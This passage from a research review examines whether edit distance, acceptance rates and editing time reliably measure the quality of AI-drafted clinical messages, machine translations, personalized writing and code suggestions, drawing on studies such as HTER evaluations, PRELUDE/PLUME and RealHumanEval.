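Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 more seconds before they began, so the total was practically the same. An edit log covers only the writing time in the middle column, where the draft appears to save time. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed in difficulty. Replies based on a kept draft were also longer, at 54 words against 34, so the clinicians may have been doing a somewhat different job.

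Drafts that nobody uses also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health workers in New York City. The drafts shortened the time to deal with a message by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds. But the workers used only 19.4% of the available drafts, and the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs how often workers read the drafts they didn't use.

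Rough arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a message takes 20 seconds to read, so its draft takes another 27. Out of 100 messages, 20 get a reply, and four of those replies start from the draft. If each of those four drafts saves 20 seconds, together they save 80 seconds, which is less than the 81 seconds it takes to read just three unused drafts.

Checking a draft doesn't always take this much effort. In a small proof-of-concept study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, orthopedic physicians needed 55 seconds on average to edit an AI-written note about a new patient and 81 seconds to write one themselves. This may be because a physician who already knows what the note should contain can check it quickly. Replying to a patient often requires working out the answer first, and the draft may not help with that.

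### Estimating edits that nobody made

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, try to estimate the editing work for patient messages without having anyone edit. They start with a reply that a clinician wrote and a draft that a language model wrote for the same message. A second model, which they call EditJudge, takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counts as an expected addition, and whatever is left over in the draft counts as an expected deletion. This gives two figures, which they combine into one:

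- precision: the share of the draft that the clinician could keep
- recall: the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains
- edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested three small language models on 300 real messages to which paid experts had written ideal replies. Without adaptation, the models averaged a precision of .07, a recall of .26 and an edit-F1 of .10. By this measure, users would have to delete almost everything in the drafts.

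The researchers then trained the models with TADPOLE, a method that uses a separate AI agent to improve replies on each of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and what to do if things get worse. The drafting model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Edit-F1 rose to .14, with precision at .13 and recall at .18.

The trained model may not save clinicians any work, even though its edit-F1 score is higher. The score rose because precision nearly doubled, while recall fell. A clinician would have less to delete but would have to add 82% of the reply instead of 74%. Seegmiller and colleagues note that edit-F1 measures how much editing is saved only if additions and deletions count equally. Deleting an irrelevant sentence takes a second or two, but a clinician has to think of a missing question and type it. If additions take much more effort than deletions, the trained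 model's drafts could take more work, although there would also be less to read.

The method also compares the draft with a reply written independently, and in translation such comparisons predicted editing time poorly. EditJudge matches content rather than exact words, which should help. But a clinician who starts from a draft may be happy with a reply they wouldn't have written themselves, and the method still counts the differences between the draft and the independent reply as editing.

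According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the messages themselves. The researchers haven't tested this yet and plan to leave measuring editing time to future work. One of them, the family physician Tim Burdick, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

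An example from the same article suggests that no fixed percentage will work for every message. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The physician changed only one sentence, and the effort was in thinking of the question.

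### Felt burden and measured time

Clinicians often say that drafts make their work easier even when their logged time doesn't fall. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts they were offered. Reading time, writing time and total reply time didn't change. But the 73 clinicians who completed the surveys reported less exhaustion, and their task load scores fell from about 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*. In another trial in Hu and colleagues' review, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed that drafts could reduce mental load, but only 41% believed that drafts could reduce inbox time.

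The pattern is fairly general. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that the drafts saved time inconsistently in real use, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* cites early studies in which software that writes up medical visits from audio recordings similarly reduced mental burden but saved only a few minutes a day.

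Both findings can be true, because revising a text may be less tiring than starting one even if it takes just as long. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest this as one reason clinicians used drafts that saved no time, but they didn't measure it. The drafts also may not explain the whole 14-point drop in task load, which is surprisingly large for a tool that people used for one reply in five. The trial compared clinicians with themselves a few weeks earlier, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain part of the drop, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys.

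Whether a designer should focus on felt burden or measured time depends on what the drafts are for. If a hospital wants to prevent staff burnout, felt burden is closer to the goal, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the drafts because they didn't save time. If the hospital plans to give each clinician more messages on the assumption that drafts save time, it needs to measure that time, including time spent on drafts that nobody used. Clinicians' impressions of how much time they save are a poor substitute.

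Both measures can also improve when physicians review drafts less carefully. A physician who skims a draft and misses an error finishes sooner and probably feels less tired, so a designer who tracks either measure should also check the quality of the replies physicians send.

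## In translation, are the least edited sentences the best ones?

Some of the worst translations need hardly any editing. In the earlier examples from Scarton and colleagues, restoring the "not" in "Do not buy this product" is one edit in a nine-word sentence, so the HTER is 0.11. The clumsy but understandable sentence about a battery needs at least five edits to become a proper fourteen-word sentence, so its HTER is at least 0.36. The translation that would mislead a buyer therefore scores about three times better than the harmless one.

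If such cases are rare, the least edited sentences could still usually be the best. Since at least 2006, translation researchers have tested this by comparing edits with human ratings of the same translations.

### The original evidence for HTER

Snover and colleagues developed HTER for GALE, a US government research program on language technology. According to *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006), the standards agency NIST ran two trials before GALE's formal evaluations, partly to test whether different editors agree.

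Snover and colleagues used 200 Arabic-to-English translations that two judges had already rated for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived. HTER correlated at .63 with the judges' average rating. (Correlations here are positive when fewer edits go with higher ratings.) BLEU, the most widely used automatic score, correlated at only .39. It counts the word sequences that a translation shares with reference translations. The two judges' ratings correlated at just .48 with each other, lower than HTER's correlation with either judge. Snover and colleagues explained that one person's ratings are noisy, so an average is a better benchmark. They suggested that counting edits could replace judges' ratings.

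### A larger test

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, argued that this evidence was too thin to justify researchers' trust in HTER. The evidence covered only one language pair and two systems, one among the best and one among the weaker. The editors had also been coached to minimize edits, which gave HTER an advantage over rival measures.

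Graham and colleagues repeated the test with translations from 131 systems in nine language pairs. Crowd workers gave each translation about 22 direct assessments on average. Volunteers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment corrected the translations, with instructions to make as few changes as possible.

The correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from .54 (English to German) to .78 (German to English), and it was below .60 for three of the nine pairs. Graham and colleagues concluded that HTER isn't a valid substitute for human assessment. But the nine correlations average .64, almost exactly the original figure, so their experiment seems to confirm the strength of the relationship, and they dispute only whether it is strong enough. At .64, edit rates account for about 41% of the variation in ratings. The differences between language pairs may be partly chance, since several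 pairs had only 70 translations. With so few, a measured correlation of .61 is compatible with a true value from about .43 to .74.

They then tested whether the remaining disagreement matters in practice. In a 2013 contest, 17 programs predicted the quality of English-to-Spanish translations without a reference translation. When Graham and colleagues compared the predictions with human ratings instead of HTER, the program in fifth place moved to first, and the one in second fell to seventh. The bottom four stayed where they were. Although HTER's correlation with the ratings in this dataset was fairly high, at .68, it was good enough to identify the weakest programs but not to choose a winner.

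Some translations in the same dataset had a low rating even though the editor changed nothing (an HTER of zero). Two of them scored 43 out of 100. In one, the editor had missed a grammatical error. The other translated "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo", a simple man. Raters marked it down because the reference translation read "un hombre sincero", a sincere man, although Graham and colleagues consider both translations defensible. Direct assessment ratings can therefore be wrong too, which accounts for some of their disagreement with HTER.

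### Ten language pairs compared

The range is wider in a larger dataset, *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020). Professional translators rated how well machine translations conveyed the original, and other people edited the same translations without seeing the ratings. The table covers about 1,000 test sentences for each language pair, most of them from Wikipedia.

| Language pair | Average rating | Average HTER | Correlation across sentences |
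|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 69 | 0.24 | .76 |
| Pashto to English | 54 | 0.53 | .71 |
| Estonian to English | 60 | 0.29 | .61 |
| Nepali to English | 37 | 0.66 | .54 |
| Khmer to English | 47 | 0.65 | .49 |
| English to German | 83 | 0.18 | .42 |
| English to Czech | 67 | 0.26 | .41 |
| Sinhala to English | 51 | 0.59 | .29 |
| English to Chinese | 63 | 0.23 | .21 |
| English to Japanese | 68 | 0.36 | .14 |

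For Romanian, the least edited sentences are usually among the best. For Japanese, the amount of editing is almost unrelated to a sentence's rating. The link between editing and ratings may be weak for German because nearly all the German translations were good, so they differed little in quality. For Chinese, editors changed something in nearly every sentence, so an edit was weak evidence of a serious problem.

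Fomicheva and colleagues explain the disagreement with two examples, both translations into Chinese. In the first, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing the rusted bars, but the translation has him rubbing a rusty pub. Raters gave it 33 out of 100, and the HTER was 0.33. In the second, two fighters battle to a standstill and knock each other unconscious. Raters gave the translation 73 because the meaning was intact, but the editor rewrote it so thoroughly that the HTER was 1.00. The second example is more convincing, because the first is presented as needing minimal editing even though its HTER is above the average for Chinese.

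### Why averages agree when sentences don't

Ratings and HTER agree much better when averaged by language pair than they do for individual sentences. Language pairs with higher average ratings mostly have lower average HTER, and the correlation between the two columns in the table is about .90. To see how this can happen, suppose an expert rates four sentences from each of two translation systems and an editor then corrects them.

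| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each sentence | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 60, 50, 40, 30 |
| Edits to each sentence | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 6, 4 |
| Average rating | 75 | 45 |
| Average edits | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The average number of edits correctly puts System A ahead. But within each system, the correlation between edits and ratings is exactly zero. System A's best sentence needed two edits and its worst needed only one.

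If we pool all eight sentences, the correlation is .64, which comes entirely from the difference between the systems. This is why Graham and colleagues objected to testing HTER on one good system and one weak one. Snover and colleagues reported that using only one of the systems made no significant difference, so the objection probably doesn't account for their result. However, with 100 sentences, they could have missed a moderate difference.

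Averages are more reliable because the size of a correction depends partly on accidents, such as whether the right phrase has one word or four. If these accidents typically move a sentence's HTER by 0.20 in either direction, they move the average of 400 sentences by only about 0.01 (0.20 divided by the square root of 400).

Averaging over many sentences helps only if edit counts misrepresent the quality of both systems to the same degree. If one system writes clumsily but accurately, and the other writes fluently but occasionally drops a "not", the fluent system will need fewer edits no matter how many sentences we average, because restoring a missing "not" takes only one edit.

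Average edit rates also have trouble separating translations of similar quality. For *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) had ten professional translators edit a mix of human and machine translations of insurance documents, telling them it was all machine output. From German to English, the edit rate (HTER) was 2.2% for the human translations and 4.7% for the machine translations. From German to Italian, the rates were 3.7% and 3.8%, and the translators changed a larger share of the human sentences (27% against 20%, a difference that could be chance). They also flagged similar numbers of errors in both, so the quality may have been close. But Fischer and Läubli had asked them not to correct style, so the edits wouldn't reflect it if the human translations were better written.

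Other measures of translation quality also perform differently on sentences and whole systems. In a contest at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but older metrics that use reference translations were better on single segments (Lavie, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Google's metric in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) clearly improved on its predecessor for single segments, but its results for whole systems were mixed.

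For AI assistants, the level that matters depends on how a developer uses the edits. A company choosing between two assistants can average over thousands of drafts. CIPHER, however, uses the edit distance for each individual draft to decide whether to keep its description of the user's preference, so it depends on the weaker of the two relationships.

### When editing effort is the right target

Scarton and colleagues reply to Graham and colleagues that ratings are the wrong standard for some purposes. A machine translation should be judged by whether readers understand it correctly if they will see it unedited, but by how much work is left if a translator will correct it before publication. HTER tracks editing time better than direct assessment does. For a translator, the missing "not" is a minor problem because it takes only seconds to restore.

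The least edited sentences are the best ones if the professional editing them notices the errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. One error reversed the finding of a medical abstract by removing the "no" from "no significant differences were found". The editors were professional translators, and nearly all of them regularly corrected machine translations. Those who worked without aids corrected only 44% of the planted errors, while those who saw highlights on words that might be wrong corrected between 60% and 63%.

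The highlights didn't help editors correct the missing negation. They marked the error for 15 of the 18 editors who had highlights, but seven of those 18 corrected it, compared with three of the six editors without highlights. An error the editor misses adds nothing to the edit count, so the translation looks better than it would have with a more careful editor.

Scarton and colleagues suggest that project managers who sort sentences by expected editing time could send the easy ones to less experienced or cheaper translators. But a fluent sentence with a missing "not" would rank as easy, so it might go to the translator least likely to catch the error.

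Effort is therefore a reasonable target for published translations as long as somebody also checks the finished text. Studies of effort don't always do this. In the earlier *DivEMT* study, Sarti and colleagues asked translators for text of publishable quality but treated assessing that quality as outside the study's scope, though they acknowledged that it matters for professional use. People also edit emails drafted by an AI assistant before sending them, but usually nobody else checks the final text.

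### Counting errors by severity

Translation companies have long judged human translators by their errors and not by the number of words a reviser changes. As Fischer and Läubli explain, a qualified rater marks each error, assigns it a type and a severity, and adds up the results:

penalty = sum over severity levels of (weight × number of errors)

Suppose a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. The missing "not" then adds 25 points, while a battery sentence with four minor errors gets only 4, which reverses the order that HTER gives. The weights are a judgment about what matters to the client. The widely used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework lets each company choose its own error types and weights.

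*QE4PE* makes it possible to compare the amount of editing with the severity of the remaining errors. All the editors corrected the same translations, and other translators then marked the errors left in a sample of 148 segments. The figures below are for Italian, where the sample had 55 major and 95 minor errors before editing. Each row averages three editors.

| What the editors saw | Share of text edited | Major errors left | Minor errors left |
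|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% | 19 | 79 |
| Highlights based on other translators' edits | 12% | 6 | 38 |
| Highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 77 |
| Highlights from a trained error detector | 16% | 28 | 71 |

The second and third groups did almost the same amount of editing, but one removed 49 major errors and the other removed 13. The group that edited least left fewer major errors than two of the groups that edited more. Each group had three editors, so individual skill may explain much of this, and the groups differed less for Dutch. But all the groups started from identical drafts, so the threefold difference in editing can't reflect draft quality. A developer who compared edit rates from two of these groups could easily conclude that one had received worse drafts.

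Recent translation contests use error severity more than edit counts. In the scoring task at WMT (2025), the human standard was either an MQM score or a rating from 0 to 100 that the rater gave after marking the exact errors. WMT (2026) made finding and marking errors its first task. The task is still difficult to automate, and Lavie reports that the 2025 systems had trouble balancing missed errors against false alarms.

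Another task at WMT (2025) measured editing but didn't treat fewer edits as better in themselves. Programs had to correct flawed translations and were scored mainly on how much the quality improved, as estimated by an automatic metric called COMET, so a program couldn't win by leaving the draft unchanged. A separate figure, the gain-to-edit ratio, compared the improvement with the amount of editing. Lavie found that even programs with information about the draft's quality had difficulty keeping their corrections small.

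## Does edit distance show whether a writing assistant has learned a person's preferences?

An expert can check whether a translation has lost a "not", but can't look up whether a particular manager likes bullet points. To test edit distance as a measure of learned preferences, researchers therefore need users whose preferences are on record, and it is easiest to invent such users.

### Agents that know part of the answer

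*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test, which the same team repeated for *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025). The test uses PRELUDE's simulated users, who have a fixed list of preferences for each type of document. For Wikipedia pages, the list is "brief, bullet points, parallel structure". The team created an agent for every possible subset of a list, which gives eight agents for Wikipedia pages: one given no preferences, one given all three, and six given one or two. If edit distance measures learning, agents given more of the preferences should write texts with a lower edit distance.

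Of the team's measures of what an agent knew, accuracy and similarity matter most. Accuracy, PRELUDE's own measure, counts a description as right if it is closer to the true list than to the list for any other document type, so a partly correct description can score the same as a perfect one. Similarity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how close the description is to the true list.

They also proposed an alternative to edit distance, the per preference-component match (PPCM). A language model rates the text separately against each item on the true list of preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts the preference) to 2 (clearly exhibits it). The PPCM score is the average of these ratings.

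The table gives the correlations from the 2025 version. They should be negative for distance and positive for PPCM.

| Setting | Distance and accuracy | Distance and similarity | PPCM and accuracy | PPCM and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRELUDE, user edits the draft | −.43 | −.39 | .42 | .42 |
| PRELUDE, user writes a separate text | −.09 | −.20 | .45 | .46 |
| PLUME, user writes a separate text | .01 | −.11 | .39 | .73 |

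PLUME, the benchmark the team built to replace PRELUDE, keeps the same tasks but uses new preferences and has the user and the agent each write their own text. On PLUME, Levenshtein distance was almost unrelated to how much the agent knew about the user's preferences, while PPCM tracked that knowledge well. The team concluded that Levenshtein distance was the weakest measure they tried, and adopted PPCM.

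### Editing a draft or writing a new one

One of their objections is that edit distance varies a lot between texts written to the same preference. They prompted GPT-4o twice for a haiku about hot dogs and once for a single short sentence. The first haiku was 17 edits from the second but only 16 from the sentence, even though both haikus were written to the same preference.

But a user who wants a haiku and gets one has no reason to turn it into a different haiku, so the edit distance is zero. The problem arises when we compare two texts written independently, as PLUME does. Nobody on PLUME edits anything, so the .01 isn't a finding about edit effort.

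The first two rows of the table support this reading. They use the same preferences and tasks but differ in whether the user edits the draft or starts afresh. The correlation with accuracy is −.43 when the user edits the draft and only −.09 when the user starts afresh. Similarly, in translation, edits to the draft tracked editing time much better than differences between the draft and an independent translation did.

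Even for separate texts, the .01 correlation understates how well edit distance performs. Dividing the distance by text length and using similarity instead of accuracy gives a correlation of −.35 on PLUME, which is still much weaker than PPCM's .73.

When the simulated users do edit, neither measure is clearly better. In the 2025 version, distance and PPCM were equal overall, and distance was slightly ahead on emails (−.26 against .18, using accuracy). In the 2024 version, PPCM was ahead overall (.46 against −.35), and distance on emails had no useful relationship with accuracy (.05). These look like noisy estimates of a relationship that is moderate at best.

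### Faults that remain when users edit

The team's other two objections do apply to edit effort. PRELUDE's simulated user edits only the drafts it finds unsatisfactory. A draft that meets 65% of the preferences may pass, and its edit distance is then zero, the same as a perfect draft's. This could affect many drafts. When Gao and colleagues had three people edit summaries to fit given styles, the editors left untouched 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of those by the agent that knew the preference. Edit distance can't rank the untouched summaries within either group.

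The draft also influences the final text. In the team's example, an agent wrongly guesses that a user likes a question-and-answer format and summarizes an article on hot dogs that way. The simulated user, who actually wants a text for young children, makes the language childlike ("yummy snack") but keeps all the questions. When GPT-4o wrote for the same preference without a draft, it produced two ordinary paragraphs. The edit distance therefore doesn't reflect the wrong format, and an agent that learns from the edited text may conclude that its guess was right.

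Baumler and colleagues found that participants' edited texts were closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to their own unaided writing.

PLUME avoids both problems by having the user write every text from scratch. That makes sense in an experiment, but people use a writing assistant so that they don't have to write from scratch.

### How fair was the comparison with PPCM?

PPCM had a large advantage because the rating model has the true preferences in its prompt. Each preference list in PLUME has four items. An agent that knows two of them will probably write a text that exhibits two, and the rating model checks for all four, so a strong correlation almost follows from the design. Even the length of the description an agent received correlated with PPCM at .71.

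A developer with real users doesn't have such a list. If they did, they could put it in the assistant's prompt and wouldn't need to infer preferences. PPCM is a reasonable measure for experiments with known preferences, but it can't replace an edit log in a product.

PPCM also gives every preference the same weight. One simulated user in PLUME wants news summaries in the style of a children's book, with ampersands instead of "and". Each of these preferences counts for a quarter of the PPCM score. Edit distance gives far more weight to the children's book style, because fixing the ampersands takes a handful of edits, while changing the style means rewriting the summary. That weighting may be closer to what a real reader would care about, but the simulated user's preferences aren't ranked, so we can't use them to check.

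The new preferences explain some of the improvement on PLUME as well. PRELUDE's email preferences include things that a language model does anyway, such as being clear. An agent that knew none of the preferences scored 0.86 on PPCM, and one that knew them all scored 1.57. Any measure will have trouble telling texts apart when they differ so little. On PLUME's emails, which call for things like blatant sarcasm, the corresponding scores were −0.91 and 1.95.

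The 2025 paper introduces PROSE, a method that learns from texts the user has written. It drafts its own version of a text, compares it with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences up to five times, then drops any item that the user's earlier texts don't support. Sixteen participants compared texts written for four of the PLUME lists. They chose PROSE combined with examples of the user's writing over CIPHER 92% of the time, and over the examples alone 69%. Ranking the three methods by PPCM score gives the same order. But the participants didn't edit anything, so the comparison gives some support for PPCM but no evidence against edit distance.

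### Fewer edits, less accurate preferences

In Gao and colleagues' own results, edit distance and accuracy conflict. They tested four versions of CIPHER, which retrieve either one or five similar past contexts and use either MPNet or BERT to find them. The table gives total edit distance and accuracy, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Version | Summaries, edits | Summaries, accuracy | Emails, edits | Emails, accuracy |
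|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, one context | 33,926 ± 4,000 | 52% ± 2 | 10,781 ± 1,711 | 44% ± 8 |
| MPNet, five contexts | 32,974 ± 195 | 48% ± 1 | 10,058 ± 1,709 | 47% ± 8 |
| BERT, one context | 37,637 ± 3,025 | 57% ± 5 | 12,634 ± 4,868 | 49% ± 13 |
| BERT, five contexts | 35,811 ± 3,384 | 48% ± 3 | 8,391 ± 3,038 | 36% ± 8 |

As with the emails, the version with the most accurate preferences needed the most edits for summaries. The evidence is slightly stronger for summaries because the runs varied less, but it still comes from only three runs.

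In three of the four comparisons, retrieving five contexts instead of one lowered both the edits and the accuracy. If this effect is real, it may be because a description merged from five sources is blander, so it identifies the user less well but is also less likely to make the draft badly wrong.

The disagreement disappears when the differences between methods are large. Every version of CIPHER needed fewer edits than the competing methods that infer a preference, and was also more accurate (their accuracy was between 22% and 30%). When the PROSE team reran PRELUDE's summaries, edit distance and PPCM ranked all six agents identically:

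| Agent | Average edit distance | PPCM |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 107.8 | −0.74 |
| Sees the user's past texts | 104.2 | −0.71 |
| CIPHER, one context | 48.0 | 0.74 |
| CIPHER, five contexts | 33.9 | 0.82 |
| PROSE | 9.3 | 1.18 |
| Knows every preference | 1.1 | 1.62 |

This resembles translation, where average edit rates could separate good systems from bad ones, but the edits made to a single sentence were a poor measure of its quality.

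On emails, PROSE cut the edit distance from 48 to 14, but its accuracy was 1%, compared with 25% for an agent that has no information about the user's preferences. The accuracy measure is more likely to be at fault than edit distance. The email preference lists overlap, so a good description of one can easily be closer to another, and PROSE's PPCM score did rise, from 0.86 to 1.10. This also casts some doubt on the −.43 correlation with accuracy, though less, because those agents received items from the true list word for word.

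### Counting revisions instead of words

Another response to the faults of edit distance is to count edits in a better unit. Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, propose "revision distance". GPT-4 lists the revisions it would make to a draft, such as simplifying a passage or reordering two references, and the distance is the number of revisions. These can move the draft toward a reference text or toward what GPT-4 judges to be a good version.

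Ma and colleagues tested the second kind on 41 writing tasks from a dataset that marks one response to each task as chosen and another as rejected. The chosen response needed fewer revisions in 76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. With only 41 tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 80s. More importantly, GPT-4's standard for a good email may not match the manager's, and the method includes no information about the person unless someone supplies it. It also gives every revision equal weight, so correcting a deadline counts the same as trimming an introduction.

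The distance in *MindCopilot* weights factual corrections and changes of meaning more heavily than surface edits. It tracked editing time better than Levenshtein, compression and revision distance. But editing time measures effort, and a user can spend a long time on a draft that matches their preferences well, for instance to check its facts.

### Ratings from people

All the correlations with known preferences come from simulated users. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documentation, objects that PRELUDE's edits aren't based on how real users edit. PRELUDE's simulated user also applies its whole list of preferences every time it edits. Edits would probably track preferences less closely if the user fixed only some things each time, as Misra and colleagues' "weak" user does.

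Gröner and Chiou provide the closest test with people. Their 30 participants rated how well each summary suited an assigned audience, from 0 to 100, then revised it. The correlation between a person's ratings and their edit distances was −.32. People tended to make heavier edits to summaries they rated lower, but the ratings account for only about 10% of the variation in how much a given person edited.

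Gröner and Chiou's study may overstate the link between ratings and edits. Participants rated each summary just before editing it, which may have nudged them to change the ones they had rated low. Of the 64 people who completed the study, Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 who left the first summary unchanged and 18 who finished in under five minutes. Many of those excluded might have edited little regardless of what they thought of the summaries.

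Large differences were again easier to see. Participants rated the summaries for busy managers about 22 points higher than those for children, and edited the managers' summaries less.

Gröner and Chiou also used BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, but its correlation with the ratings was .37, barely stronger than that of Levenshtein distance. The two measures gave nearly the same information for these edits (they correlated at −.92), so the weak link to ratings probably has more to do with how people edit than with how the edits are measured.

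People edited differently from GPT-4o, which simulated users in one version of the experiment. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. People often just cut sentences, while GPT-4o rephrased them. Gröner and Chiou describe the simulated styles as more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes the preferences behind them easier to infer. Correlations from simulated users may therefore overstate how well edit distance shows whether an assistant has learned a person's preferences.

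Ratings are a noisy standard as well. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators had trouble telling personalized texts from ordinary ones and often answered "both". Their agreement was .78 on content, .64 on style and only .40 on copy-editing. Gröner and Chiou's participants had an easier job because they rated texts for a described audience, but some of the gap between their ratings and their edits is surely due to noise in the ratings. Their task also leaves out personal taste, because they were editing for children or managers rather than for themselves.

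## Do accepted and kept suggestions show what programmers find useful?

Code is easier to check than a summary written to someone's taste. Researchers can test it and time how long a programmer takes to finish a task, so they can compare the suggestions programmers accept and keep with what helps them.

### What goes with feeling productive

In 2022, GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested a few words or lines of code while the programmer typed. The programmer could accept or ignore each suggestion. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage logs. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score.

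The logs recorded whether users accepted each suggestion and whether it was still there up to ten minutes later. A suggestion counted as mostly unchanged if its edit distance from the current code was below 33%. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the survey score.

| Usage measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of displayed suggestions accepted (acceptance rate) | .24 |
| Share of displayed suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | .22 |
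| Share of displayed suggestions accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | .17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | .16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | .06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | .04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | .00 |

The last three rows measure only retention and show almost no relationship with how productive people felt. The second and third rows show a stronger relationship because they count only suggestions that users accepted, so they partly measure acceptance.

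Ziegler and colleagues had expected retention to be the better measure, since a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes has wasted their time twice. Their explanation is that a rough template can help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post about the study, similarly reports that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. If so, how much people edit accepted suggestions is a poor guide to how helpful they find a coding assistant.

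However, these correlations compare users, not suggestions. An enthusiastic user may accept more suggestions and also give higher ratings, even if everyone gets equally good code. Each user may still get more out of the suggestions they edit less, but this study couldn't detect that.

Even the best measure, with a correlation of .24, explains only about 6% of the variation in the survey score between users, and adding the most useful second measure (suggestions displayed per hour) raises the total only to 6.2%. Acceptance also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. Among US users it was 23.5% on weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, mostly because of who was coding and whether they were coding at their usual times.

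The survey score also measures only perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but didn't finish tasks measurably faster.

### Close to correct, or correct

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) compared edit distance with tests of whether the code works. They showed professional programmers short coding problems, each with a correct solution and a language model's attempt. The programmers rated whether the two were equivalent, how useful the attempt would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix. The analysis covers 46 programmers and 290 attempts by five models.

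Nobody edited the code, so the researchers estimated the editing from the correct solution:

edit similarity = 1 − (character edit distance between attempt and solution) / (length of the longer of the two)

| Measure | Correlation with rated usefulness |
|---|---|
| Rated ease of fixing | .94 |
| Rated equivalence to the correct solution | .87 |
| Passes its tests | .62 |
| Edit similarity | .48 |
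| Tests and edit similarity combined | .70 |

The .94 correlation between how much programmers valued code and how easy they expected it to be to fix may be weaker support for edit effort than it seems. The researchers described usefulness as being a good starting point, which is close to asking how much work is left. Each programmer also gave both ratings moments apart.

Edit similarity did much worse, and the tests were better even at predicting rated effort (.62 against .48). One reason is that, as with independent translations, a correct program can look nothing like the reference solution. For instance, it might use a loop where the reference uses a function that calls itself.

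The combined measure avoids this by adding the edit similarity to the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and capping the total at 1. Code that passes scores 1 however it is written, while code that fails scores its edit similarity. This partial credit matters because programmers rated 42% of the failing attempts at least somewhat useful. In one case, the code failed only on negative numbers, and adding a call to the absolute-value function fixed it.

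Among failing attempts, a large edit distance was a fairly good sign the code was useless, but a small distance didn't reliably mean it was useful. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which tests and edit similarity disagreed, so the correlations may differ for a more typical mix of code.

### Preferences against the clock

Both studies used programmers' opinions as the standard. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead timed 243 people, mostly students, as they solved short coding tasks with different models or with no AI. Those with AI used either autocomplete or a chat window. The table covers the three models offered in both forms. The last column pools both forms and compares the time per task with the average of 400 seconds without AI.

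| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds faster |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds faster |

A company that ranked the models by acceptance or copying would put CodeLlama-34b last, although people worked faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b (23% faster in the chat version). Users complained that the larger model's suggestions were often irrelevant or in the wrong programming language, and that its chat answers were slow. They may still have worked faster with it because an obviously irrelevant suggestion takes little time to dismiss, while a plausible but wrong one can take minutes to debug.

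The study shows that measures of acceptance and copying can miss a real difference in speed. It doesn't show that people prefer the less helpful model, because the two CodeLlama models differed so little on these measures that the differences could be due to chance.

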